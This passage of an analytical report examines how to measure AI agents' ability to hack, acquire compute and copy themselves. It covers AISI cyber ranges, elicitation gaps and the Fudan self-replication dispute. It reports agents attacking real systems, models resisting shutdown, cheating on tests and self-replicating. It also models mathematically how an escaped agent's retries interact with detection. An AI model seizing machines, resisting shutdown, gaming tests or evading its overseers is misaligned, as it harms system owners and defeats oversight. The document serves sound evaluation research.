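### Striking anecdotes

Demonstrations, like tests, can mislead, particularly when people hear about them second-hand. *Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI (2025), compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people didn't intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and famously signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Researchers collected such moments without working out how often they would occur by chance.

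The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. Nim's famous sentence of 16 signs was a repeated request for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in much of the work on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theory and exaggerated language. One of their examples involves an AI getting help from people, which acquiring compute might well require. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described the model trying to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit and pretending to be blind so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out bots. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model, which couldn't do so itself, so the episode doesn't meet the definition of an end-to-end demonstration. Many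 people nonetheless repeated the story as evidence of what AI could do on its own.

Proponents of this view also propose a check on claims that models resist being switched off. In some experiments, researchers told a model to finish a set of problems and then told it to shut down, and it sometimes kept working. The check is to give a model a harmless conflict, such as asking it to recommend one dessert and then telling it that another is better. If it wavers in the same way, the shutdown experiments may have measured confusion over conflicting instructions rather than resistance to being switched off.

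This criticism bears much more on propensity than on capability. Researchers need to know how often models seize computers, and under what conditions, to claim that models tend to do it, but a single success is enough to show that a model can, provided researchers can tell from the record who did each step. Summerfield and colleagues say they don't mean to dismiss the risk and want better methods because they take it seriously.

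Some of their objections don't apply to the July attack, since nobody invented a story to provoke it and the victim was real. Its interpretation is still open to dispute. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that the word "rogue" treats software as a person and obscures other issues. The agents were trying to do well on a test, so their attack is good evidence that agents will take over machines when it helps with a task, but much weaker evidence that they want computing power for its own sake.

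### When the first evidence is the harm

If only real performance counts, nothing will count as evidence that an AI can keep control of computers against their owners' will until an AI is doing it. How bad that would be depends on whether small failures come before large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that they will, and think that events in 2026 supported this. The agents' behaviour became widely known while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks, and the public reacted fiercely. On this view, the world can learn from real events while the harm is still tolerable.

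The AI Futures Project compares waiting for certainty with the early weeks of COVID-19. In March 2020 some people extrapolated the growth in cases and expected a pandemic, while others thought this required too many unproven assumptions. By the time the assumptions had proved correct, the best moment to prepare had passed. The group acknowledges that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing, and argues only that uncertainty about a danger is not a reason to act as if there were none.

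Both sides could accept that harm grows gradually and still disagree about waiting, because gradual harm can still grow faster than people respond to it. AISI estimated in February that models' hacking abilities double every 4.7 months, but nobody knows whether the damage models can do grows as fast. If it did, a defence that took 18 months to build after the first small incident would face a threat about 14 times as large as the one that prompted it. If damage doubled every three years instead, the threat would grow by about 40% in that time, and learning from incidents would be workable.

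Narayanan and Kapoor no longer think action on hacking should wait for a complete demonstration. They write that nobody can yet be certain whether AI will favour attackers over defenders, but that the evidence already warrants urgent action.

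## Whether success on the steps adds up to success on the chain

Anyone who acts before a complete demonstration has to estimate the chance of one from scores on separate steps. The simplest method is to multiply them. If an agent gets one attempt at each of n steps, and its chance of passing a step doesn't depend on how the others went, then

P(whole chain) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

By this product rule, an agent that passes each of six steps 90% of the time completes all six in 53% of its runs. At 80% per step it completes 26%, and at 50% per step under 2%.

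Because the success rates of the steps multiply, ability on long chains also seems to appear suddenly. On a chain of 32 steps, an agent that passes each step 80% of the time finishes fewer than one run in a thousand. At 98% it finishes about half. Testers who score only complete runs would see almost no successes during most of that improvement, and then a sharp rise.

### Where the product rule goes wrong

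Multiplying the pass rates of the steps can underestimate the pass rate of the whole chain, because steps often fail for a shared reason. Suppose half of an agent's runs start with a faulty network connection and fail every step, while the other half pass every step. Each of six steps then has a 50% pass rate, and so does the whole chain, although multiplying the six rates gives under 2%.

Alternative routes have a similar effect. An agent that can't rent a server may be able to break into one. If each method works half the time, independently of the other, an agent that can try both gets a server 75% of the time. If every step had two such routes, the agent would complete a six-step chain in 18% of its runs.

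Other omissions make the product of the step success rates too high. If the testers left out a step that the agent passes one time in ten, a predicted 53% should have been about 5%. Errors can also surface late, for example when a cloud provider closes an account it had approved. Testers often start each step from a clean state they have prepared, whereas in a real chain the agent starts from whatever its earlier work left behind.

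Some recorded passes aren't genuine either. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models AISI checked for cheating in its hacking tests tried it, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems outside the test. If an agent found the answer online, its pass doesn't show that it could do the step against a real target, for which nobody has posted an answer. Breaking into the testing system takes some hacking skill, but not the skill the test was meant to measure.

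### What a pass@10 score hides

Component scores often allow several attempts, as RepliBench's pass@10 scores do, but the product rule needs the chance of success on one. If all ten attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, a pass@10 of 50% means that

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.5, so p ≈ 6.7%.

An agent with that success rate and one attempt at each of six steps would complete the chain about once in 11 million runs.

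But if the score is an average over several tasks, the same 50% could come from an agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. Its single-attempt success rate would also be 50%, and further attempts would not raise its score. Mixtures of easy and hard tasks fall between these cases, so a score of 50% is consistent with an average single-attempt rate anywhere from 6.7% to 50%.

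Agents tend to repeat their results. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's tests in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were either all passes or all failures. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. An agent that fails a step ten times may therefore face an obstacle that ten more attempts won't overcome. On the steps it can do, it is probably more reliable than one would infer from the 6.7% figure.

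### Retries and the risk of being caught

A real agent could also retry, as long as nobody stopped it. Let p be its chance of success on one attempt, and d the chance that a failed attempt ends the run, perhaps because it alerts the owner of the machine. The agent's chance s of eventually getting through the step has two parts. It may succeed at once, or it may fail without being stopped and be back where it began:

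s = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)s

Solving for s gives

s = p / (p + (1 − p)d).

With p = 50% and d = 10%, the agent completes one step 91% of the time and six such steps 56% of the time. With p = 6.7% and the same d, it completes one step 42% of the time and six about 0.5% of the time. The table gives the chance of completing six steps for other values.

| Success on one attempt | d = 0 | d = 1% | d = 10% | d = 50% |
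|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 99% | 94% | 72% |
| 50% | 100% | 94% | 56% | 9% |
| 6.7% | 100% | 46% | 0.5% | under 0.001% |

In a sandbox, d is usually zero, so every agent with any chance of success eventually finishes. In the first column, skilled and clumsy agents therefore differ only in how long they take. In the last column, the agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts is more than 100,000 times as likely to finish as the one that succeeds on 6.7%. A test without a penalty for failure is therefore most misleading about agents that need many attempts.

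The formula can be rearranged as odds. The odds of getting through a step are the odds of succeeding on one attempt, divided by d:

s / (1 − s) = [p / (1 − p)] / d

Halving the chance of being caught therefore helps an agent as much as doubling its odds of success on each attempt.

In both forms, only failures attract attention, but a successful theft of credentials can also set off an alarm. If each completed step carries a 10% chance of exposing the agent, an agent that never fails would still complete six steps undetected only 53% of the time.

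Running more agents raises the chance that at least one completes the chain. If 700 agents, roughly the number in the July attack on Hugging Face, each attempted all six steps separately and had a 0.5% chance of finishing, the chance that at least one would finish would be about 97%. This holds only if the agents' outcomes are independent. But defenders who catch one agent can block its method for all the others, and agents built on the same model are likely to make the same mistakes.

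### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

The product rule requires someone to divide a task into steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a version that uses time instead. In his model, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a human. Its chance of completing a task that takes a human t hours is then

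S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the agent's half-life. This is the same quantity as METR's 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of 12 hours would complete half of all 12-hour tasks, a quarter of 24-hour tasks and a sixteenth of 48-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, whatever steps it contains.

The model also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to be more reliable. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord found that the model fitted METR's early data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter. He took this as a hint that long tasks consist of many subtasks and that agents recovered poorly from mistakes. Humans did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. Their success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half,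 which implies 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate at 12 hours was above 20%.

Later measurements fit less well. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that 80% horizons were a sixth to a quarter as long as 50% horizons, and the gap has since widened for some models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file as of October 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon if the failure rate were constant |
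|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 95 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 114 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 232 minutes |

These estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, and most of the tasks behind METR's original calculation took people eight hours or less. Still, the pattern suggests that agents fail some fairly short tasks and complete more long ones than a constant failure rate would predict.

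In 2026 Ord changed his mind and, as Zhao reports, concluded that agents probably don't have a half-life and that their failure rate falls as a task goes on. That would matter for replication, because an agent that got through the early steps would become steadily more likely to finish.

Zhao argues that the curves can't establish this, because they combine different kinds of tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the rest. It completes 75% of one-hour tasks. If its failure rate were constant across all tasks, it would complete 5% of ten-hour tasks, but it completes 47% because it finishes nearly all of the easier ones. The agent's overall failure rate therefore appears to fall with time, even though it is constant within every task.

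Repeated runs can partly separate the two explanations because they show how much tasks differ. Zhao reanalysed METR's runs and found no model whose runs clearly supported a failure rate that falls as a task goes on. For five leading models in METR's older set of tests, the data suggested a rising rate, under assumptions that can't be tested with the data. In the newer set, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. A constant failure rate is now best treated as a simple baseline, and nobody can estimate the odds of completing a week-long chain from a time horizon with much confidence.

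Lengthening the same task gives more direct evidence. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did this across 10,664 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, success fell geometrically with length, as it would if the failure rate were constant. In the other eight, success stayed high up to some length and then collapsed, so a tester who stopped just short of that length would have had little warning.

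Engineers can also prevent errors from accumulating. An agent that makes one error per thousand steps would have practically no chance of getting through a million steps, yet *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed that many in the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Its error rate per step stayed stable as the puzzle grew. However, the puzzle was unusually suitable because the agents had the strategy in their prompts and every step had a known correct answer. An AI looking for a server to hijack would have neither, though it could get useful feedback from commands that fail.

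### Google DeepMind's methods for rare successes

If an agent completes a chain once in a thousand runs, testers would need thousands of runs to measure its success rate. In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to avoid running so many. Their results are out of date because the models they tested are now obsolete, but evaluators still use the idea behind the first method.

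Testers can estimate a low success rate on a long task by dividing the task into milestones. They start the agent at each milestone as if it had completed the earlier ones, run it several times, and multiply the success rates. Suppose a task has three milestones, each with a 10% success rate. A hundred runs of the whole task would probably produce no successes. A hundred runs at each milestone would produce about ten successes per milestone, enough to estimate the overall rate of one in a thousand.

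The other method is for agents that can't pass a milestone. At each step the model generates several possible actions, and the testers rank them by the probability the model assigns them. A human expert picks the highest-ranked action that would make progress. If that is the i-th action, the testers multiply the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)). Picking the first action halves the estimate, and picking the third divides it by 12.

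Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested both methods on ten tasks easy enough to measure directly. Each task had two to eight milestones, and each part depended on the one before. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, running the agent on each task 100 times from start to finish and 100 times at each milestone. They did only three runs per task with the expert, who chose from 16 actions at each step.

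| Task | Actual success rate | Milestone estimate | Expert-help estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate quantities of freon | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Follow puzzles through a series of folders | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Debug a program and use its output | 40% | 36% | 5% |
| Modify a program, run it and modify it again | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 58% | 44% | 3% |

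The milestone method gave estimates that were too low, and on seven of the ten tasks the actual success rate lay outside its 97.5% confidence interval. Some agents reached the right answer without passing every milestone in the right order. When Højmark and colleagues counted these runs as failures, the average success rate was 46%, close to the estimate of 44%, so multiplying the milestone success rates was not the main source of error.

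The expert method did far worse because it halves the estimated success rate at each milestone even when the agent's first idea is right. The doubling task has eight milestones. If the expert accepts the first suggestion at every one, the formula gives 1/2⁸, or 0.4%. That was the method's estimate for an agent that succeeded 96% of the time.

Errors that make an agent look less capable than it is are dangerous in a safety case. The milestone method's largest relative error was on the hardest task, where the true success rate was 30 times the estimate. This was one task out of ten, but the method was designed to measure rare successes.

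### What a failed attempt costs

Phuong and colleagues' estimates concern a single complete trial. An escaped agent could keep trying, and its chances would then depend on how much progress each failure destroyed. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate these chances in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*. Suppose the agent must pass k milestones and makes B attempts in total, each at a single milestone and each with a small chance p of success. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, its chance of finishing is roughly B × pᵏ. If it keeps all its progress, the chance is roughly (Bp)ᵏ / k!, which grows much faster with B.

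They applied this to "Implement paper", one of DeepMind's self-proliferation tasks. Two early Gemini models had each failed all ten runs at each of the four milestones. An agent with an 8.8% chance of passing each milestone would still fail 40 times in a row 2.5% of the time, so these results can't rule out such an agent with more than 97.5% confidence. If each failure sent that agent back to the start, it would have about a 0.6% chance of finishing within 100 attempts. If it kept its progress, it would need only four successes in those 100 attempts and would have about a 98% chance of finishing.

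The same 40 failures therefore show, with 97.5% confidence, that the risk stays below 1% for at least 169 attempts in one case but for only ten in the other. Both figures assume that the agent has no alternative route and is no more likely to succeed in the real chain than in the test.

Acquiring compute would probably involve both failures that leave an agent's progress intact and failures that erase it. An agent whose installation crashes can try again on the same server. If the server's owner finds the agent and shuts it out, it may lose everything it had on that machine, unless it has already put a copy elsewhere. One surviving copy would bring it much closer to keeping its progress.

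### AISI's cyber ranges

AISI's simulated networks allow a direct comparison between success on the steps and success on the whole chain, because AISI records both how many steps an agent completes and whether it finishes. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, according to a summary on 4o4-ai.

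Agents got further with larger token budgets. Each doubling of the budget improved performance by about the same amount, and AISI found no point at which the gains stopped. Larger budgets also helped in its separate tests of single hacking skills, where models solved around 8% of the tasks only after 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. A tester who stopped before 10 million tokens would have recorded these tasks as failures.

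Some of this gain comes from extra chances to retry. When AISI described its ranges in 2026, they had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so agents could retry without consequence. On a real network, an agent that uses ten times as many tokens may also give the owner more chances to notice it.

By April, Opus 4.6 was averaging 16 steps on The Last Ones and Claude Mythos Preview 22. An average of 22 could mean that every run stopped two thirds of the way through, or that some runs finished while others stalled early, so we also need counts of complete runs. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed this range in 6 of 10 attempts in May, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported.

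The product rule would have predicted these results badly. GPT-5.5 passed 71% of AISI's expert-level single tasks. At 71% per step, it would complete all 32 steps about once in 50,000 runs, but it completed them in nearly a third of its runs. Finishing that often with one independent attempt per step would require a pass rate of about 96% on each step. Many of the 32 steps are probably easier than an expert-level task, and an agent in the range could retry when it failed.

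The number of steps also predicted difficulty poorly. The newer Mythos Preview finished the seven-step Cooling Tower range in only 3 of 10 attempts, half its success rate on the 32-step range, The Last Ones. That implies a pass rate of about 84% per step on Cooling Tower and 98% on The Last Ones. Each range's designers decide what counts as one step, so two chains of the same length may have little in common.

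The newest result, from December 2026, comes from Zero Energy, a range with no list of steps to score. AISI spent five months building it to simulate the network of a company that does sensitive research. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has strong security controls and no planted route for an attacker. The agent had to work out how to gain administrative control of the research systems. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would manage it.

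Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that weren't cut short, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate in that setting is above 78%. The successful agents formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

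Several conditions made the attack easier. A configuration error let the agents reach internal systems without first breaking into them, though they still had no login credentials. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' protections against credential theft because it didn't work well in the simulation. The models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products. However, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI thinks better tools or a larger budget could improve the results further, and described them as "a floor, not a ceiling".

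Zero Energy provides strong evidence that an agent can plan and complete a long intrusion, but much less evidence about whether it would be caught. Automated protection software was running, but no person or AI responded to alerts. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

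The limited evidence on evasion suggests slower progress. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in September and found a sharp rise in the model's ability to find and exploit flaws, but its evasion score was 52%, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. By the retry formula, though, an agent that fails less often can get further without getting better at hiding, because there are fewer failed attempts to notice.

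## How far elicitation and scaffolding change the result

Most scores from capability tests, like AISI's Zero Energy results, are lower bounds on what a model can do. An agent may fail because the model lacks the ability, or because the testers wrote a poor prompt, left out a tool it needed or stopped it too early. A pass, however, can overestimate what the agent can do on its own, because the engineers who built the scaffold may have done some of its work.

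### How testers cause failures

Some agents fail because they refuse. In one of the tests that Kinniment and colleagues ran in 2023, an agent had to get a consenting student's university password with a phishing email. It refused ten times, in about 6% of its actions. The overseers edited each refusal and let the agent continue, because they were testing its capability rather than its propensity. Not every tester corrects for refusals in this way. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), the safety report for the o1 model, says that the earlier o1-preview often refused to build an imitation of OpenAI's own service, which lowered its scores on some steps of the replication tests. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 records of past tests, which found both refusals and faults in tool use.

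The wording of the instructions can matter just as much. In the load-balancing test from *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, OpenAI's o4-mini made at least one copy of itself in 90% of runs. When the instructions also forbade it to use the cluster's resources, the figure fell to 20%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 100% to zero, while Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 100%. The added instruction didn't remove any model's ability to copy itself, so a tester who ran only the second version could have wrongly concluded that a model that obeyed was unable to do so.

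Small token budgets have become a bigger problem in testing as models have improved. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, extra tokens rarely changed a result until about November 2025, because agents lost track of their work or couldn't recover from errors. Newer models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow, so a small budget can understate what they can do. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time on 2 million tokens and 30% of the time on 50 million. A single run at the larger budget cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60, but the cost adds up because a reliable estimate takes many tasks and several runs of each.

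*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended testing beyond hacking to mathematics, medicine and software, and allowed models 10 to 1,000 times the usual number of tokens. When an agent's record of its work grew too long, the model replaced the older part with a summary. The agent could also submit up to 999 answers to the same task. On several tests, scores kept rising well past the usual token budget, by up to 25 percent according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. Gains on other tests were weaker. Newer models usually benefited more, so a tester who keeps the same budget from year to year may underestimate each new model by more than the last.

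### Measuring the gap and allowing for it

Nobody can observe the best score a model could possibly reach. Evaluators instead improve the set-up and see how far the score rises, which gives them a minimum:

elicitation gap ≥ (score with the best set-up tried) − (recorded score)

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) measured how much the scaffold changes a model's score on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds. The first was a simple loop in which the model thinks and acts in turn, the second made the model write a full plan before acting, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that checked progress. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the first scaffold and 84% in the third. These scores exclude runs affected by a software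 fault.

Gaps of this size have appeared on other tests, including SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well models fix real software bugs. Starace cites an earlier study in which Pimpale and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on it. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* compares a public scaffold with OpenAI's own on the same test, though the two versions of the model differed slightly.

| Model and test | Weaker set-up | Stronger set-up |
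|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, harder GAIA tasks | 56% | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SWE-bench Verified | 33% | 62% |
| o3-mini, SWE-bench Verified | 39% | 61% |

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. GPT-5.5 fitted the prediction, with only 6 points between its best and worst scaffold on the harder tasks. Opus did not fit it, because its gap of 28 points was the largest in the study, larger than those of the two smaller Claude models. A more elaborate scaffold can also lower scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 23% on the easier tasks when it had to write a full plan first. The simple loop had different tools from the other scaffolds, which may explain part of the gap in scores between them.

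Starace also found that when a tool failed partway through a harder task, agents in the simple loop still reached the right answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% for agents using the planner, actor and rater. An agent trying to install itself on an unfamiliar machine will almost certainly hit errors, so a scaffold that helps it recover could change whether it completes the whole chain of steps.

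To compare techniques in a common unit, Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 how much extra training compute would have improved a model as much as a better prompt, tool or scaffold did. Most of the techniques they surveyed improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* gives a similar range.

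Researchers can also hide a known ability in a model and see whether testers can find it. In 2024 researchers trained "password-locked" models, which showed a skill only when the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good demonstrations often brought the skill back without the password. Further training was less reliable when good demonstrations weren't available, and testers would have none if a model could do something that no human could show it.

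Since part of the gap always remains, evaluators add a safety margin. METR (2024) advised testers to give a model at least basic training in following instructions and using tools, and the best scaffold available, though it described its advice as reasoned guesses. In a companion study that tried to measure the gains from further work on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agents, METR (2024) explained that the margin allows for the chance that a developer may improve the model before the next round of tests, or that somebody may steal the weights and improve it themselves.

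A developer using such a margin would treat a model as safe only if

measured score + margin < threshold.

Suppose the threshold is a 20% success rate, the measured score is 5%, and the evaluators add a margin of 10 points. The model passes because its adjusted score of 15% is below the threshold. But if it were the model in AISI's illustration, a larger token budget would raise its success rate to 30%. A margin based on past gains from better prompts may be far too small to cover gains from larger token budgets.

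Fixed margins have another weakness once a company releases a model's weights, because anyone can then work on improving the model for years. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that a developer probably can't simulate what the whole machine-learning research community might do, and suggests forecasting improvements and monitoring them as they arrive. A developer should therefore state how long it expects a margin to hold.

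### Fudan University and the developers' ratings

The best-known dispute over elicitation began in December 2024, when *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Fudan University in Shanghai, reported that two models with downloadable weights could copy themselves without human help. The following March, the same team's *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 32 models. It reported that 11 of them succeeded at least once in ten attempts, although some passages give the number as nine. The two best, Mistral-Large and Qwen2.5-32B, each succeeded seven times. One model that succeeded three times could run on a mid-range personal computer.

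The count of 11 is a minimum, because some of the other 21 models may be able to succeed but have failed all ten attempts by chance. A model with a true success rate of 26% would fail ten times in a row about once in 20.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models on replication tasks and reached a more reassuring conclusion. OpenAI gave o1 its lowest rating, Low, for autonomy. Pan and colleagues also list o3-mini among the models that developers considered a minimal risk, but OpenAI had rated it Medium because it was good at programming, although it didn't pass the main replication tasks. Early Gemini models completed few of DeepMind's tasks, which included installing a small open model, Mistral 7B, on a cloud server.

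Better models can't explain Fudan's result, because the models it tested ranked well below o1 on public leaderboards. The tests also differed a great deal, and the table compares Fudan's with those OpenAI gave o1. A GPU is the kind of chip that runs large models.

| | Fudan | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Copy itself to a second machine and start the copy | Three separate tasks: rent a GPU server, set up Mistral 7B, and build a service that checks its users through the Bitcoin network |
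| Instructions | The goal in one sentence, with an address and login details | For Mistral 7B, a detailed specification of the finished service |
| Starting access | Login details, the model's weights, start-up scripts and a GPU | A GPU for the Mistral task, but no account with a cloud company for the rental task |
| Scaffold | A command line, a memory and a prompt asking for a three-step plan | A simple program that ran the model's Python code, and a separate browser tool |
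| What counted as a pass | The copy runs and answers a greeting | Staff find no major part missing |

The access each agent started with probably explains the largest share of the disagreement. A Fudan agent got a machine by sending its login details to a server on the local network. OpenAI's agent had to register with a cloud company as a new customer. Pan and colleagues argue that their test covers the same abilities as the developers' tests, including authentication, but sending two web requests with a valid login is much easier than opening an account. They also treat acquiring resources as a separate ability from replication, so their result doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding that its models couldn't rent a server.

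The task accounts for much of the remaining difference. Each Fudan agent started with a working installation of itself in a folder, including a script that launched the model and a program that launched the agent. A person could have made the copy in five steps: get the machine, transfer the folder and install the required packages, check the weights, run the script, and run the program. The agents had to work out these steps themselves and notice which packages the team had deleted from the list of requirements. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had to set up a model that wasn't already running.

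Pan and colleagues consider their own task the more serious one because a full copy could then copy itself. They are right about the danger, but that doesn't make the task harder. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a critique of the first Fudan paper on the forum LessWrong, calls the task "rather trivial" and adds that METR's definition of autonomous replication also requires an AI to earn money and buy compute with it. The critique still concludes that the Fudan team succeeded where OpenAI had failed, and credits the scaffold and the choice of task.

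The instructions could have made success more or less likely. Fudan's instructions left the agent to find its own method, which made the task harder, but the file names in the folder gave strong hints. OpenAI's instructions were more explicit, but each extra requirement gave the agent another way to fail.

Grading made the two results look further apart than they were. OpenAI's automatic grader sometimes passed o1 on the Mistral and Bitcoin tasks. Staff read those runs and found that the agents had left out major parts without mentioning it, for example by installing an easier model than Mistral 7B. OpenAI counted these runs as failures, which seems right. If it had relied on the grader, it would have reported occasional successes on two of its three main tasks.

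Nobody knows how much the scaffold contributed. Pan and colleagues think earlier testers failed to draw out their models' full ability, and the Fudan scaffold was more structured than OpenAI's. But they never ran their agents without the planning prompt, so they can't show that it made a difference. There is some support for their view in OpenAI's results, where a better scaffold was associated with a rise from 39% to 61% in o3-mini's bug-fixing score. Yet OpenAI ran the replication tasks on that model with a simple program it had written for o1. Running both tasks in both scaffolds with the same model would settle the question, but neither OpenAI nor the Fudan team reports having done so.

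Both results can be true because they cover different tasks. Some open models from 2024 could start a copy of themselves on a machine they were given, while stronger models couldn't reliably get a machine or build a new service to a specification. Whether the open models had crossed a "red line" depends on how many of the steps toward independent replication the line includes.

### How much of a pass belongs to the engineers

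A scaffold can give an agent a plan, a memory, tools or a list of targets. An AI acting alone would have to create or find these for itself, so a pass may partly reflect the engineers' skill. The way to find out is to remove one aid, run the test again, put the aid back and remove the next. Engineers call this an ablation. If s is the success rate with every aid in place and s₋ᵢ is the rate without aid i, then that aid contributes

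cᵢ = s − s₋ᵢ.

In the Fudan test, for example, the researchers could remove the planning prompt, then the start-up scripts, then the login details. If the agents still succeeded without the prompt but failed without the scripts, they could plan the job themselves but couldn't install a model from scratch. Readers would then know which part of the task they could expect an agent to do in other settings.

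Pan and colleagues similarly changed the target machine, testing one model, Qwen2.5-72B. They removed software that the model needed, blocked the network ports it used or left too little disk space. The agent still copied itself by installing the missing software, stopping other programs and deleting files to make room. This is reasonable evidence that the model didn't need a machine set up in advance, but the paper gives no success rates for these runs, and the agent kept its login details, scripts and planning prompt.

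Most ablations need more than ten runs per condition. A fall from seven successes in ten to none would be clear, but a difference of seven against four would arise about 37% of the time even if the aid did nothing. Testers need roughly 40 runs with the aid and 40 without it to have a good chance of detecting a true fall in the success rate from 70% to 40%. Prism, a tool built by Thomson, reduces the labour by having AI agents change one feature of a test at a time and rerun it.

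Removing aids one at a time can also mislead when two of them do the same job. An agent given both a start-up script and a manual may succeed when either one is removed but fail when both are, so each would appear to contribute nothing. Testers can catch this by also starting from a bare set-up and adding the aids back one at a time.

Some aids don't weaken a pass as evidence. Ordinary commercial agents already come with a command line, a memory and some way of planning, and an agent that copied itself could take its scaffold along, as the Fudan agents did. Supplying login details or lists of vulnerable servers does weaken the evidence, because an AI acting alone would have to obtain them. Kinniment and colleagues gave their agents accounts for most tasks because the agents often failed to create their own, so a pass on one of those tasks doesn't show that the agent could have completed that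 step.

Feedback can also improve an agent's results. McFadyen and colleagues told the agent whether each answer was correct in one condition, and only that the answer had been saved in the other. The feedback helped most on a test of expert knowledge and a test of software engineering, where the agent could use it to guide its search. Real computers give some feedback of this kind, such as whether a password works, but an intruder gets no signal when the owner has noticed the intrusion. Passing a test with the help of feedback is therefore better evidence that an agent could break in than that it could stay hidden.

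Ablation can't settle everything, because models increasingly recognise tests and may perform differently in them.

### What a report has to disclose

AISI asks testers to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell whether a model failed because it was weak or because its budget was too small. McFadyen and colleagues want testers to report scores across a range of budgets and to compare generations of models only at matching budgets. Both requests mainly help readers interpret failures, and to interpret a pass, readers also need to know what the agent had at the start.

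| What to disclose | What readers can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| The exact instructions, and how often the agent refused | Whether it was unable or unwilling |
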